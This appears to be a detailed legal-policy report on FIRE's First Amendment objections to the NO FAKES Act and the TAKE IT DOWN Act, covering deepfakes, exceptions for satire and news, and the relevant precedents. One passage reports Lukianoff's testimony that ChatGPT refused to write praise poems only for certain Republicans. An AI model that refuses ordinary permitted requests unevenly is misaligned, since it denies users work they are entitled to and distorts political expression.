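# FIRE and Greg Lukianoff on the NO FAKES Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

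## FIRE, Greg Lukianoff and the First Amendment tests they apply

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE, is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that defends freedom of speech through lawsuits, research and public campaigns. The historian Alan Charles Kors and the civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate founded it in 1999 to defend students and professors. In 2022 the group extended its work beyond campuses and changed the last word of its name from "Education" to "Expression". Its president and chief executive is Greg Lukianoff, co-author of *The Coddling of the American Mind* and *The Canceling of the American Mind*.

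FIRE objects to two federal measures on AI-made likenesses. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress as S. 4591 and H.R. 8915, would give every person a property right in "digital replicas", meaning realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, law since May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. FIRE's objections rest on the First Amendment, which forbids the government, but not private companies, to abridge the freedom of speech. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* examines an episode in which OpenAI stopped users of its video app Sora 2 from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. The company was probably free to do so, but a law ordering the same thing would raise a constitutional question.

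Most of FIRE's writing on AI bills comes from its staff. John Coleman, who works on legislation, wrote the group's main attack on the NO FAKES Act, *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. He spent more than six years as a counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, according to his FIRE staff profile, *John Coleman*. Ari Cohn, lead counsel for tech policy, speaks for the group on platforms and AI tools. FIRE's site also carries a critique of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, *Government AI regulation could censor protected speech online*, but its author, Edan Kauer, is a former intern and a Georgetown undergraduate, so the piece has less weight than a statement from FIRE's lawyers. In June 2026, FIRE signed a joint letter against the NO FAKES Act with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others.

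### What Lukianoff himself has said

Lukianoff's own statements are more about AI and knowledge than about faces and voices. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) told a House subcommittee that the worst danger government poses on AI is "regulatory overreach" that limits its use as a tool for discovering things. In his view, a "regulatory panic" could leave a small number of Americans deciding which ideas and questions everyone else may explore. Heavy rules would also favor the few companies able to comply, leaving the public with fewer rival systems to check against one another.

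Under questioning, Lukianoff spoke mostly about political bias. The transcript, House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), has him describing an experiment in which FIRE asked ChatGPT for a poem on why each member of the committee was the best politician in the country. It refused, he said, only for certain Republicans. (The senior Democrat on the panel produced a ChatGPT poem in praise of one of them, the chairman. Lukianoff answered that results vary from one try to the next, and that FIRE had screenshots.)

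Lukianoff came closer to the subject of this report in May 2025 with *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), a Reason essay written with Brendan McCord and Philipp Koralus. It warns of a future in which "liability fears will chill speech" and platforms delete anything that looks risky. The essay appeared three days before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, and its complaint about algorithms trained to "err on the side of removal" resembles critics' complaint about the act. But the essay is about private AI systems acting as hidden censors, and its practical proposal is $1 million in grants from FIRE and McCord's Cosmos Institute for open-source projects. Two months later, in *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie*, Lukianoff and Goldstein (2025) took on a different kind of law, state bans on discrimination by algorithms.

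Neither the testimony nor the *Reason* essay names either federal measure or mentions deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), partly because sponsors introduced both bills after the testimony. Lukianoff takes a general position, which FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on 'chilling threat' to free speech* (2024) sums up as advice to work within existing law and First Amendment doctrine. The clause-by-clause objections come from Coleman and other critics, and it would be a stretch to attribute them to Lukianoff.

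### The argument, premise by premise

FIRE begins with the claim that expression made with AI is still expression. "People, not technologies, have rights," as FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* puts it, and people keep those rights whether they speak through a printing press, a camera or an image generator. FIRE reasons that since government may not censor a painting of an actual person for looking too lifelike, it may not censor a deepfake for that reason alone. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) extended this protection to the people who build AI tools and the people who read or watch the output.

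Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been talking with one of its characters, took his own life. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank that shares much of FIRE's outlook, treats the ruling as a mistake. Specialists still disagree. *Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reports a Vanderbilt debate in November 2026 on whether, and how far, the Constitution protects AI speech. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) recorded in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both the view that everything an AI system produces is speech and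 the view that none of it is.

Much of this dispute, though, is about machine output whose words no person chose. Deepfakes are an easier case for FIRE because someone usually decides to make the fake, and someone decides to post it. Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the legal site Lawfare, made this point on FIRE's podcast, in *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*. He finds the idea of free-speech rights for autonomous machines "repulsive", but he regards making a deepfake as almost always human work and thinks any rights belong to the person who distributes it.

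Once a deepfake counts as speech, the First Amendment protects it unless it falls into one of a few categories that the Supreme Court has recognized. One is fraud, a false representation meant to get money or something else of value from someone. FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* gives the example of a Hong Kong finance worker who sent $25 million to scammers after a video call with a deepfaked chief financial officer. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a reputation; if the victim is a public figure, the speaker must also have known it was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. Sending someone a generated picture of oneself attacking them may be a true threat. Blackmail with a fake video is extortion, as Free Speech Center's *Dealing with deepfakes* notes, and the Constitution does not protect speech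 that forms part of a crime. Obscenity legally covers only sexual content that is patently offensive, appeals to a prurient interest and lacks serious value. Sexual abuse material depicting real children is also unprotected.

The list does not include lying in itself. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and declined to treat falsehood alone as unprotected. FIRE supports this rule because it believes a government with a general power to punish misinformation would use it against its critics.

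The last premise is that a content-based law reaching beyond these categories must ordinarily pass a demanding test called strict scrutiny. A law is content-based if it applies because of what the speech conveys. A ban on deepfakes of candidates is content-based, unlike a limit on how loudly anyone may play a video in the street. In FIRE's account, the government must show that there is an actual problem, that it has a compelling reason to address it, that nothing short of limiting speech would work, and that the law reaches no further than necessary. For instance, a state that wants to jail people for sharing a fake clip of a senator would have to explain why a prompt public rebuttal or a defamation suit would not be enough.

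FIRE predicted in 2024 that the existing deepfake laws were very unlikely to survive this test, and for election laws the prediction has held up fairly well. A federal court blocked a California law on deceptive political media about two weeks after the governor signed it. In 2026 a federal judge permanently barred enforcement of a Hawaii law against reckless distribution of deceptive media about candidates, which Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes as a win for satire. But the First Amendment protects speech about candidates most strongly, so these cases are weak evidence about laws on fake nudes or cloned singers. Defenders of the TAKE IT DOWN Act use the same test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argued that the act fits the existing framework, serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

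Three other terms recur in FIRE's writing, the first of which is overbreadth. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may forbid. A ban on sexual deepfakes would be overbroad if, for example, its wording covered a substantial amount of protected speech such as obvious caricatures of a president in a bathtub. A court can strike down an overbroad law as a whole, even in a case brought by someone whose own speech the state could have punished. Kauer cites *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) against the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In that case, the Supreme Court found a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography overbroad because it reached images that involved no actual child. The same statute also covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. The challengers had not contested that part, and the Court left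 it alone, noting that such images involve the interests of real children. The precedent is less useful against the Act than it looks, because a deepfake nude of a classmate is much closer to those altered pictures than to the images in the part the Court struck down.

Vagueness is a different fault. A law is vague when an ordinary reader cannot tell what it forbids. FIRE's example is a Minnesota statute on election deepfakes whose prohibition depends partly on "intent to injure a candidate". Both a prosecutor and a person about to post a fake clip of a governor forgetting the name of his own state would have to guess whether the clip would injure him.

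People who have to guess whether a law covers their speech often give up lawful speech for fear of a lawsuit or a charge. This is called the chilling effect. A comedian might shelve a sketch that uses a senator's cloned voice, even though a judge would probably consider it parody. Writing about an earlier version of the NO FAKES Act, TechFreedom (2024) argued that individual speakers are unlikely to know whether one of the bill's exclusions covers them and cannot afford to go to court to find out. That is a plausible prediction about behavior, but it is hard to check because nobody can count the speech that people decided not to publish.

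### Is a realistic fake closer to impersonation than to opinion?

There is a serious argument against treating deepfakes as ordinary speech. A photorealistic video of a woman confessing to theft asserts that something happened rather than expressing a view about her, and because she appears to be the one speaking, viewers take it for her testimony. When a cartoonist mocks her, viewers can tell that the cartoonist is the one talking, but the fake video hides its maker. The law has long treated this kind of conduct as impersonation, and even the lead opinion in *Alvarez*, which protected lies about medals, described laws against impersonating government officers as legitimate.

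Two law-journal pieces develop this idea but take nearly opposite views of the deepfake creator's state of mind. *Digital Doppelgängers* contends that the existing exceptions presuppose a human actor whose mental state courts can judge, whereas deepfakes spread falsehood at scale without authorship or intent. It therefore calls for a new, narrow exception. *Deepfakes Policy Implications of the First Amendment Right of Publicity* (2025) argues that a culpable state of mind is easier to presume with a deepfake than with a printed story, because the creator knows the deepfake is false and works to make it look real. The second argument is better, given how much human choice goes into most deepfakes. Its weak point is the step from knowing that an image is fake to wanting people to believe it, since a parodist can do the first without the second.

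FIRE concedes in its guide that some deepfakes may amount to forgery, fraud, defamation or impersonation, and says that laws against those things already apply. But it denies that realism alone proves deceit. The Dalí Museum in Florida used a deepfake to let visitors meet the dead painter, and *The Mandalorian* used one to bring back a young Luke Skywalker. Both were meant to look real but defrauded no one. If impersonation is wrong because it deceives and injures people, a statute should require proof of deception and injury, and FIRE complains that deepfake laws commonly require neither.

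That is a good answer to a law triggered by realism and lack of consent, but it works less well where the injury does not depend on anybody being fooled. A fake nude of a named woman humiliates her even with the word "fake" printed across it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* describes the spread of intimate images without consent as a form of sexual abuse, a claim more about conduct and privacy than about truth. Some of FIRE's podcast guests raised the same problem. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that some harmful deepfakes would count as obscenity, defamation or false light (a tort for portraying someone misleadingly) but that many would fit no exception. Wittes worried more about teenagers than about presidential candidates, who can answer back, and thought regulation should start with the targeted harassment of individuals.

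When British and European politicians threatened to ban the platform X because users were making sexualized images with its AI system, Grok, including some of minors, Cohn said in a FIRE statement that the answer to unlawful content is to prosecute "those individuals responsible" and leave the tool alone. But prosecutors need a statute that covers the image. A fake nude of an adult that is labeled as fake deceives nobody, so it is not fraud and probably not defamation, and it may well not be legally obscene. No federal criminal law was aimed at such images until May 2025.

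## The NO FAKES Act's right in a person's likeness and its exceptions for parody and news

The NO FAKES Act would let a woman shown in a fake sexually explicit picture sue the person who posted it. Labeling the picture "fake" would not be a defense, and the bill's exceptions for speech do not apply to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. FIRE mostly objects to the rest of the bill, which would give the same right to a senator whose cloned voice is used in a comedy sketch, and later to the senator's heirs.

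### From a 2023 draft to a stalled bill

The NO FAKES Act began as a discussion draft in 2023. Sponsors introduced versions in 2024 and 2025, but neither passed, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current text on May 20, 2026. He has fifteen co-sponsors from both parties, the most active of whom is Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

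Opponents had about a month before the committee vote. Trendacosta (2026), writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, called the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas. FIRE signed its coalition letter the same month. On June 17, Mullin (2026) said in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that EFF had signed a letter asking the Senate Judiciary Committee to hold the bill back unless it was revised.

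The committee advanced it the next day on a voice vote that Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes as unanimous. That is accurate but a little misleading, because four senators (the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt and the Democrat Alex Padilla) voiced concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Padilla also said the new version was a substantial improvement.

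On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips the vote and fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, asking whether the law might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Coons replied that this was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Senate leaders can still schedule an ordinary vote, but the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

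### What the right covers

The version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) that the committee sent to the full Senate defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings and images in which the person never performed or appeared, and real ones in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance or appearance. A new song in Taylor Swift's cloned voice would qualify, as would a real interview with a governor that somebody has altered with AI to make him sound drunk. A pencil caricature would not qualify because it isn't highly realistic, and neither would a human impressionist's performance, because no computer generates the voice.

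Every human being, "living or dead", would have the right to authorize such replicas. Nobody could sell the right while alive, but an adult could license it for up to ten years at a time in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. After death, the right would pass to the person's heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that the person's voice or likeness had been in authorized public use during the previous two years.

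The committee's amendment made that showing easier by counting a film or recording that is still on sale as authorized public use. A movie star's family could therefore keep renewing the right by filing notices for as long as somebody sells the old movies, while the right in a plumber's likeness would normally lapse after a decade.

A person becomes liable by making a replica available to the public without the right holder's permission. Making one and keeping it private is not a violation, although Donaldson summarizes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" replicas. FIRE warns, correctly, that merely sharing a disputed clip can invite a lawsuit, but to win against an ordinary user the right holder must show that the user knew the clip was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Oddly, this rule protects someone who reposts a fake presidential speech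 believing it is real, while someone who gets the joke and reposts it for that reason needs one of the exceptions.

The bill also applies to companies and programmers who offer tools for making replicas. FIRE argues that the phrase "primarily designed" is vague enough to cover open-source developers and small startups whose models sometimes output a face or voice resembling a real person's. The 2026 text mostly resolves this concern. It covers a tool only if making unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" is the tool's main purpose, its only significant commercial use or what it is marketed for. Another clause protects the makers of all other tools from liability for replicas their users post. A general image generator is therefore outside the bill even if it can produce a recognizable image of Tom Hanks.

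The bill's exception for satire still leaves a gap. It concerns the use of a replica, and a voice model is a tool for making replicas, so it is unclear whether the exception would help a comedian who trained a voice model on one president and put it online for other comedians. This problem is much narrower than the one FIRE describes.

### How it differs from the right of publicity

Most states already recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control mostly commercial uses of their name, image or likeness. The typical defendant is a company that puts an actress's face on a billboard without her permission. FIRE complains that the NO FAKES Act drops the commercial limit and turns "a narrow protection into a broad property right". FIRE is right about the commercial limit, because the liability clause doesn't require that anyone sell or advertise anything. A teenager who posts a realistic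 fake of his mayor for fun would therefore have to rely on an exception.

State laws protect likenesses more strongly than FIRE's account suggests, though. California already protects some celebrities' likenesses for 70 years after they die. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Roll Call says influenced the federal bill, created a right in a person's voice and visual likeness.

The NO FAKES Act would leave much state law in place. It would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims under law that existed on January 2, 2025, or under state statutes on election-related or sexually explicit replicas. NetChoice, a tech industry group, complains that the bill fails to create the uniform national standard its sponsors promised. People who make political videos would be subject to the new federal right in addition to any state election law.

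### The exceptions, phrase by phrase

The sponsors answer the free-speech objection by saying the exceptions are explicit. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, says the bill excludes certain replicas "based on recognized First Amendment protections". *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act* (Patience, 2026) reports that the National Association of Broadcasters agrees that the bill preserves those protections. The broadcasters' opinion deserves some weight because their stations would depend on the news exception, but they have lawyers, unlike most editors of neighborhood newsletters.

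That exception covers a "bona fide" news, public affairs or sports account if the replica is the subject of the account or "materially relevant" to it. FIRE predicts that, at best, an attorney will have to review every story about a political deepfake and that, at worst, politicians will sue journalists whose coverage they dislike. The first prediction seems exaggerated. A report about a fake robocall that plays the robocall is an easy case, because the replica is the subject of the story. A podcast that uses a senator's cloned voice to read the senator's leaked emails aloud is a harder case, because the voice adds drama but may not be materially relevant.

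"Bona fide" has a history in broadcasting law, where the equal-time rule for candidates exempts bona fide newscasts and interviews. Courts could draw on that history, but it developed around licensed stations and offers little guidance on whether a partisan YouTube channel produces bona fide news.

The documentary exception allows a replica to portray someone in a documentary, historical or biographical manner, with "some degree of fictionalization". It does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. FIRE says this condition negates the exception and makes any realistic re-creation "legally radioactive". That overstates the effect, because a filmmaker who clearly captions a synthetic clip should keep the exception. A filmmaker who uses such a clip to fill a gap in archival footage without telling viewers would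 probably lose it.

Another clause, under which disclosing the use of AI is not a defense, makes this less certain than it should be. The sensible way to reconcile the two is that a caption cannot excuse an otherwise unlawful replica but can show that the film gave no false impression. The bill does not spell this out, though a documentary maker's insurer would probably want it to.

One exception covers commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, provided the speech is "bona fide" and the use of the replica is "consistent with the public interest" in speech of that kind. FIRE's article does not discuss the second phrase, which could be the more dangerous of the two. It could mean that the public has an interest in parody as such, so every genuine parody qualifies, or that a judge must decide whether a particular parody benefited the public. The grammar favors the first reading,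 and a court that wanted to avoid a constitutional problem would choose it. "Bona fide" can mean "genuine", which is harmless, or "in good faith", which would put a comedian who despises the senator she is mocking at risk of losing the exception.

### The Reagan lesson

In FIRE's best-known example, a fourth-grade teacher uses AI to make a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, then faces thousands of dollars in damages because the video "looks too real". FIRE wrote this about the 2025 version of the bill, and the outcome would be different under the 2026 text.

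Reagan's heirs could probably claim the right in his likeness, but they would have to register it. He died in 2004, so the ordinary ten-year term ran out long ago, and the text that Coons introduced in May contained no clear way to revive the right. The committee added a way for the heirs of anyone who died at least ten years before the law's enactment. They could register the right within 90 days of the law's taking effect if they showed authorized public use during the two years before enactment. Reagan was a film actor, and films on sale appear to count as such use. The right would end in 2074 at the latest. If his heirs missed the registration deadline, the teacher would not need anyone's permission.

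Suppose they register in time. The 2026 bill exempts accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without any commercial purpose, and it exempts their employees when they are doing their jobs. A teacher at an accredited public school could show the video in class without liability. The historical exception would probably protect her as well if she told the children that a computer had made it. (She might not have shown it to "the public" in the first place, a term that the bill leaves undefined.)

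FIRE's example no longer applies to most teachers, and FIRE should stop using it in that form. It still has some force for people who teach outside schools. A father who teaches his children at home and posts the lesson on YouTube would have only the historical exception, and so would a for-profit tutoring company. Some states make accreditation optional, so it is unclear whether the bill exempts schools that never sought it. Blackburn's office says the revised bill exempts "research institutions", but the text lists only libraries, archives and educational institutions. A museum like the one in Florida that used a deepfake of Salvador Dalí would have to argue that it counts as an accredited educational institution, get permission or rely on the historical exception.

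### Who decides what is satire?

In June 2026 a video on X showed an AI-made likeness of Becca Balint, Vermont's Democratic congresswoman, in front of the statehouse. "Straws are banned, and if those farmers don't like it, they can leave," she says. A likeness of Mark Coester, who was seeking the Republican nomination to run against her, then climbs into a backhoe, scoops her up and drops her into a dumpster. Coester told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that he had shared the video but not made it, and called it "obviously satire". Neither campaign produced it, according to WAMC's *Vermont Congresswoman Becca Balint discusses issues including an AI video* (2026).

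Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat and co-sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, said on the day of the committee vote that the video "was not satire" because it used Balint's image and voice to assert positions she completely opposes (Office of Sen. Peter Welch, *Welch Calls for Support to Advance Bipartisan "NO FAKES Act"*, 2026). Hank Poitras, who posted the video, argued the opposite in a lawsuit. According to the suit, only a very young child or an unusually gullible person would believe the scene, in which Balint wears a French-style beret on her way into the dumpster (Robinson, *Content creator 'Planet Hank' sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*, 2026).

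Nobody will believe the dumpster, but someone who sees only the first few seconds might believe the line about farmers. As a whole, the video looks like crude satire, and a court applying the bill ought to protect it. But Balint would have the right to sue, and she told WAMC that she had introduced the NO FAKES Act and gave the video as an example of why. Because a sponsor and a co-sponsor both condemned such an absurd video as deception, it is harder to believe that the word "satire" in the bill will reassure a nervous amateur.

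Vermont's own law is less strict, requiring a disclosure on deceptive AI media about a candidate in the 90 days before an election and exempting parody. The state attorney general's office told Poitras that it would end its inquiry if he brought the video into compliance, which probably meant adding a caption. He sued anyway, on First Amendment grounds. A caption would not be a defense under the NO FAKES Act. This is a serious weakness if a court applies strict scrutiny to a case about political speech, because the government would have to explain why a caption is not enough to keep voters from believing a fake.

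Almost any reading of "bona fide" satire would include The Onion, Cruz's example, because it exists to publish satire. Paid attack ads are more difficult. In the Texas Senate race, the group Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign featuring a deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). PolitiFact (2026) traced the claim that he "loves trans children" to a 2023 interview in which he praised children who came to the state capitol to speak up for themselves. His campaign said that the ads distorted his likeness. They did, but satire usually distorts its subject, so the exception should cover the song.

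It should give less protection to an ad in which a digital replica of a senator calmly announces a made-up plan to abolish Social Security. The bill's sponsors have a much better case for restricting that ad, because it contains no joke and its only criticism of her depends on viewers believing the fake.

### What performers want, and what the Supreme Court has said

The bill's strongest supporters are people who earn a living with their voices and faces. SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters, released an open letter supporting it, with more than 16,000 signatures. Copyright protects a singer's recordings but not the sound of her voice, so a stranger can clone her voice and release a new song that competes with her work without copying any of it. The RIAA, the record companies' trade group, presents the bill as a way for every American to keep control of their voice and likeness.

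Victims' groups want the NO FAKES Act for a different reason. The list of supporters published by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn (2026) includes RAINN, which works against sexual violence, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Under the Act, a person whose face appears in a pornographic fake can sue without having to prove deception or wait for a prosecutor to take up the case.

The Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity partly supports the performers. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), an Ohio television station filmed a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act at a county fair and showed it on the news without his consent. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station from having to pay him. People who could watch the act at home had less reason to buy a ticket, and the Court compared his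 interest to a copyright. An album made with a clone of a singer's voice threatens the singer's income in much the same way.

The case is a limited precedent for the NO FAKES Act. The station broadcast a real performance, whereas a digital replica shows one that never happened. Zacchini sought money, not a court order to stop the broadcast, which the Act would let right holders seek. Most importantly, his claim rested on an act he sold, whereas a congresswoman does not charge people to hear her opinions about straws.

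For political targets, the closer precedent is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had published a fake liquor advertisement in which the televangelist Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a publication without showing a false statement of fact that the publisher knew to be false or recklessly failed to check. The Court also refused to base liability on a jury's view that the parody was outrageous or on the publisher's wish to hurt. Reading "bona fide" as a test of the satirist's motives, or "public interest" as a test of the joke's worth, would conflict with that ruling.

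FIRE therefore has the stronger argument on political satire, while the sponsors have the stronger one on cloned performances that compete with the performer's own work. *Falwell* is weaker support for FIRE's position when the fake is convincing, because the magazine won that case over an advertisement nobody could have believed. The Court has not yet decided how to treat a public figure's suit over a realistic fake that its maker calls satire and many viewers believe.

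## The TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on intimate images and its passage in 2025

The TAKE IT DOWN Act began with a case at a Texas high school. On October 2, 2023, fourteen-year-old Elliston Berry of Aledo woke up to messages from a friend saying that nude pictures of her were circulating. A boy at her school had used an AI app to make fake nudes of Berry and eight of her friends from ordinary social media photos, then sent them to other students from several Snapchat accounts. Berry's mother told a Senate hearing, in *Testimony of Mrs. Anna McAdams* (2024), that when friends asked the boy why, he said he wanted to "ruin the girls".

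He got probation on a misdemeanor charge, and his record was due to disappear when he turned 18. The school board said its code of conduct had no rule covering what he had done. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for eight and a half months, until the staff of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company.

In June 2024 Cruz, who blocked the NO FAKES Act on free-speech grounds two years later, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and twelve other senators. Senator Cory Booker briefly delayed the bill over its vague language and criminal penalties, then accepted modest changes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The Senate passed the bill that year, but it failed along with a spending measure that Elon Musk helped defeat, according to Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries*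 (2025).

On the second attempt, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49–1 on April 8 and adopted none of the amendments that Democrats offered, including one from Debbie Dingell of Michigan to protect constitutional speech. The House passed it 409–2 on April 28. The two members who voted no, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, both warned of censorship. President Trump signed the bill on May 19.

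The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a law about expression, even if it is a justified one, because it bans publishing certain pictures based on what they show. Cruz's claim that the bill did not remotely revolve around free speech, reported in The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025), therefore can't be right.

### What the Act makes a crime

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) punishes people who use an online service to knowingly publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person. The term comes from a 2022 law, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* in the U.S. Code. A picture qualifies if it shows uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, or if it shows sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct.

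The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction, made or altered by computer, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from a real one. It therefore does not cover a cartoon of a naked senator. A photorealistic fake with the word "fake" printed across it is harder to classify, because a defendant could argue that viewing the picture as a whole includes reading the label. If courts accept that argument, the Act will not cover some of the pictures that humiliate people without deceiving anyone.

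Prosecutors must prove different things depending on whether the person pictured is an adult and, if so, whether the image is real.

| Picture | What prosecutors must prove besides knowing publication | Longest prison term for publishing | Longest prison term for threatening to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, of an adult | The publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when the picture was obtained or made; the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; the publisher intended harm or the publication caused it | 2 years | 2 years |
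| Fake, of an adult | The person did not consent; the other elements are the same, apart from the expectation of privacy | 2 years | 18 months |
| Real, of a minor | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | 3 years | 3 years |
| Fake, of a minor | The same intent | 3 years | 30 months |

The Act exempts police work, reports of unlawful content, attempts to help the person depicted, and good-faith disclosures for medical, scientific, educational or legal purposes. People may also publish pictures of themselves. The "public concern" element further protects speech about adults. Greeno's law-journal note *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (2025) gives the example of a commentator who shows clips of a sexual deepfake that a politician has made of a rival.

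Two parts of the crime are less clear. The Act does not define "publish", and *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, suggests a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message is not publishing it. The Act also excludes child pornography, which older and harsher laws already cover. Greeno finds it unclear which fakes of minors that leaves for the Act to cover. Most likely, it leaves those that show only nudity. A fake of a fifteen-year-old standing naked in a locker room may not show the "sexually explicit conduct" that the child pornography laws require, but it does show what the Act calls an intimate depiction.

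The first conviction under the act came on April 7, 2026, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had harassed at least six women and sent pornographic AI videos of at least one of them to her co-workers. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

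The new law can account for only a small part of that sentence. Publishing a forgery carries three years at most, and Strahler's campaign ran from December 2024 to June 2025, so most of it took place before the Act became law. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to apply the Act's wording to a disputed picture.

### Would the ban reach a beach photo?

FIRE has said much less about this law than about the NO FAKES Act. It appears to have published only Kauer's article on the law and issued no formal statement or letter. Twelve organizations wrote to the Senate against the bill in 2025, and EFF's list of signers does not include FIRE. The objection that follows is therefore best read as Kauer's own.

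Kauer argues that the Act is "dangerously vague" because people will disagree about what counts as "arousing", "humiliating" or "degrading". To avoid penalties, platforms might censor a family beach photo, a sports team picture or an image of someone's scars.

In the statute, however, those words describe the intent of a person who publishes a picture of a minor, not the picture itself. They matter only if the picture already meets the definition of an intimate depiction. A photo of a girls' swim team does not meet it, because the photo shows no uncovered genitals or nipples. Posting it is therefore not a crime under the Act, even if the poster wants to humiliate the team.

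The definition may cover some images of clothed people. Sexually explicit conduct includes "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and in *United States v. Knox* (1994) a federal appeals court held that this does not require nudity. But the videos in that case zoomed in on the clothed crotches of young girls, which makes them very different from a team photo. A picture of a real child that meets this test would also normally be child pornography, so the Act's offense would not apply.

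Kauer's beach photo is a stronger example if the child in it is a naked toddler, since the picture then shows uncovered genitals. The parents who post it still commit no crime, because they don't intend to humiliate the child or arouse anyone. Kauer wants to remove the intent requirement that protects them. That requirement also protects a news site that posts a war photograph of a naked child, since the offense involving minors has no exception for matters of public concern.

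Kauer's worry about how platforms will behave is better founded. But the duty to remove pictures within 48 hours of a request does not depend on anyone's intent to humiliate or arouse. If a platform deletes the toddler's photo, it will probably be because it acted on a complaint without checking it, and a clearer definition of "degrade" would not prevent that.

### Two precedents named *Ashcroft*

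Kauer's main precedent is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the ruling on computer-generated child pornography. The ban in that case covered any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, so it could apply to a film in which adult actors played teenage lovers. The government argued that such pictures might encourage child abuse, but the Court found this link too indirect.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only images of identifiable people, so a picture of an invented person can't violate it. It punishes publication because publication harms the person shown, the kind of direct injury missing in *Ashcroft*. Lower courts have treated this difference as important. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the First Amendment did not protect a picture that put a real child's face on another person's nude body, and a second appeals court ruled similarly in 2011 about pictures that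 put girls' faces on women's bodies.

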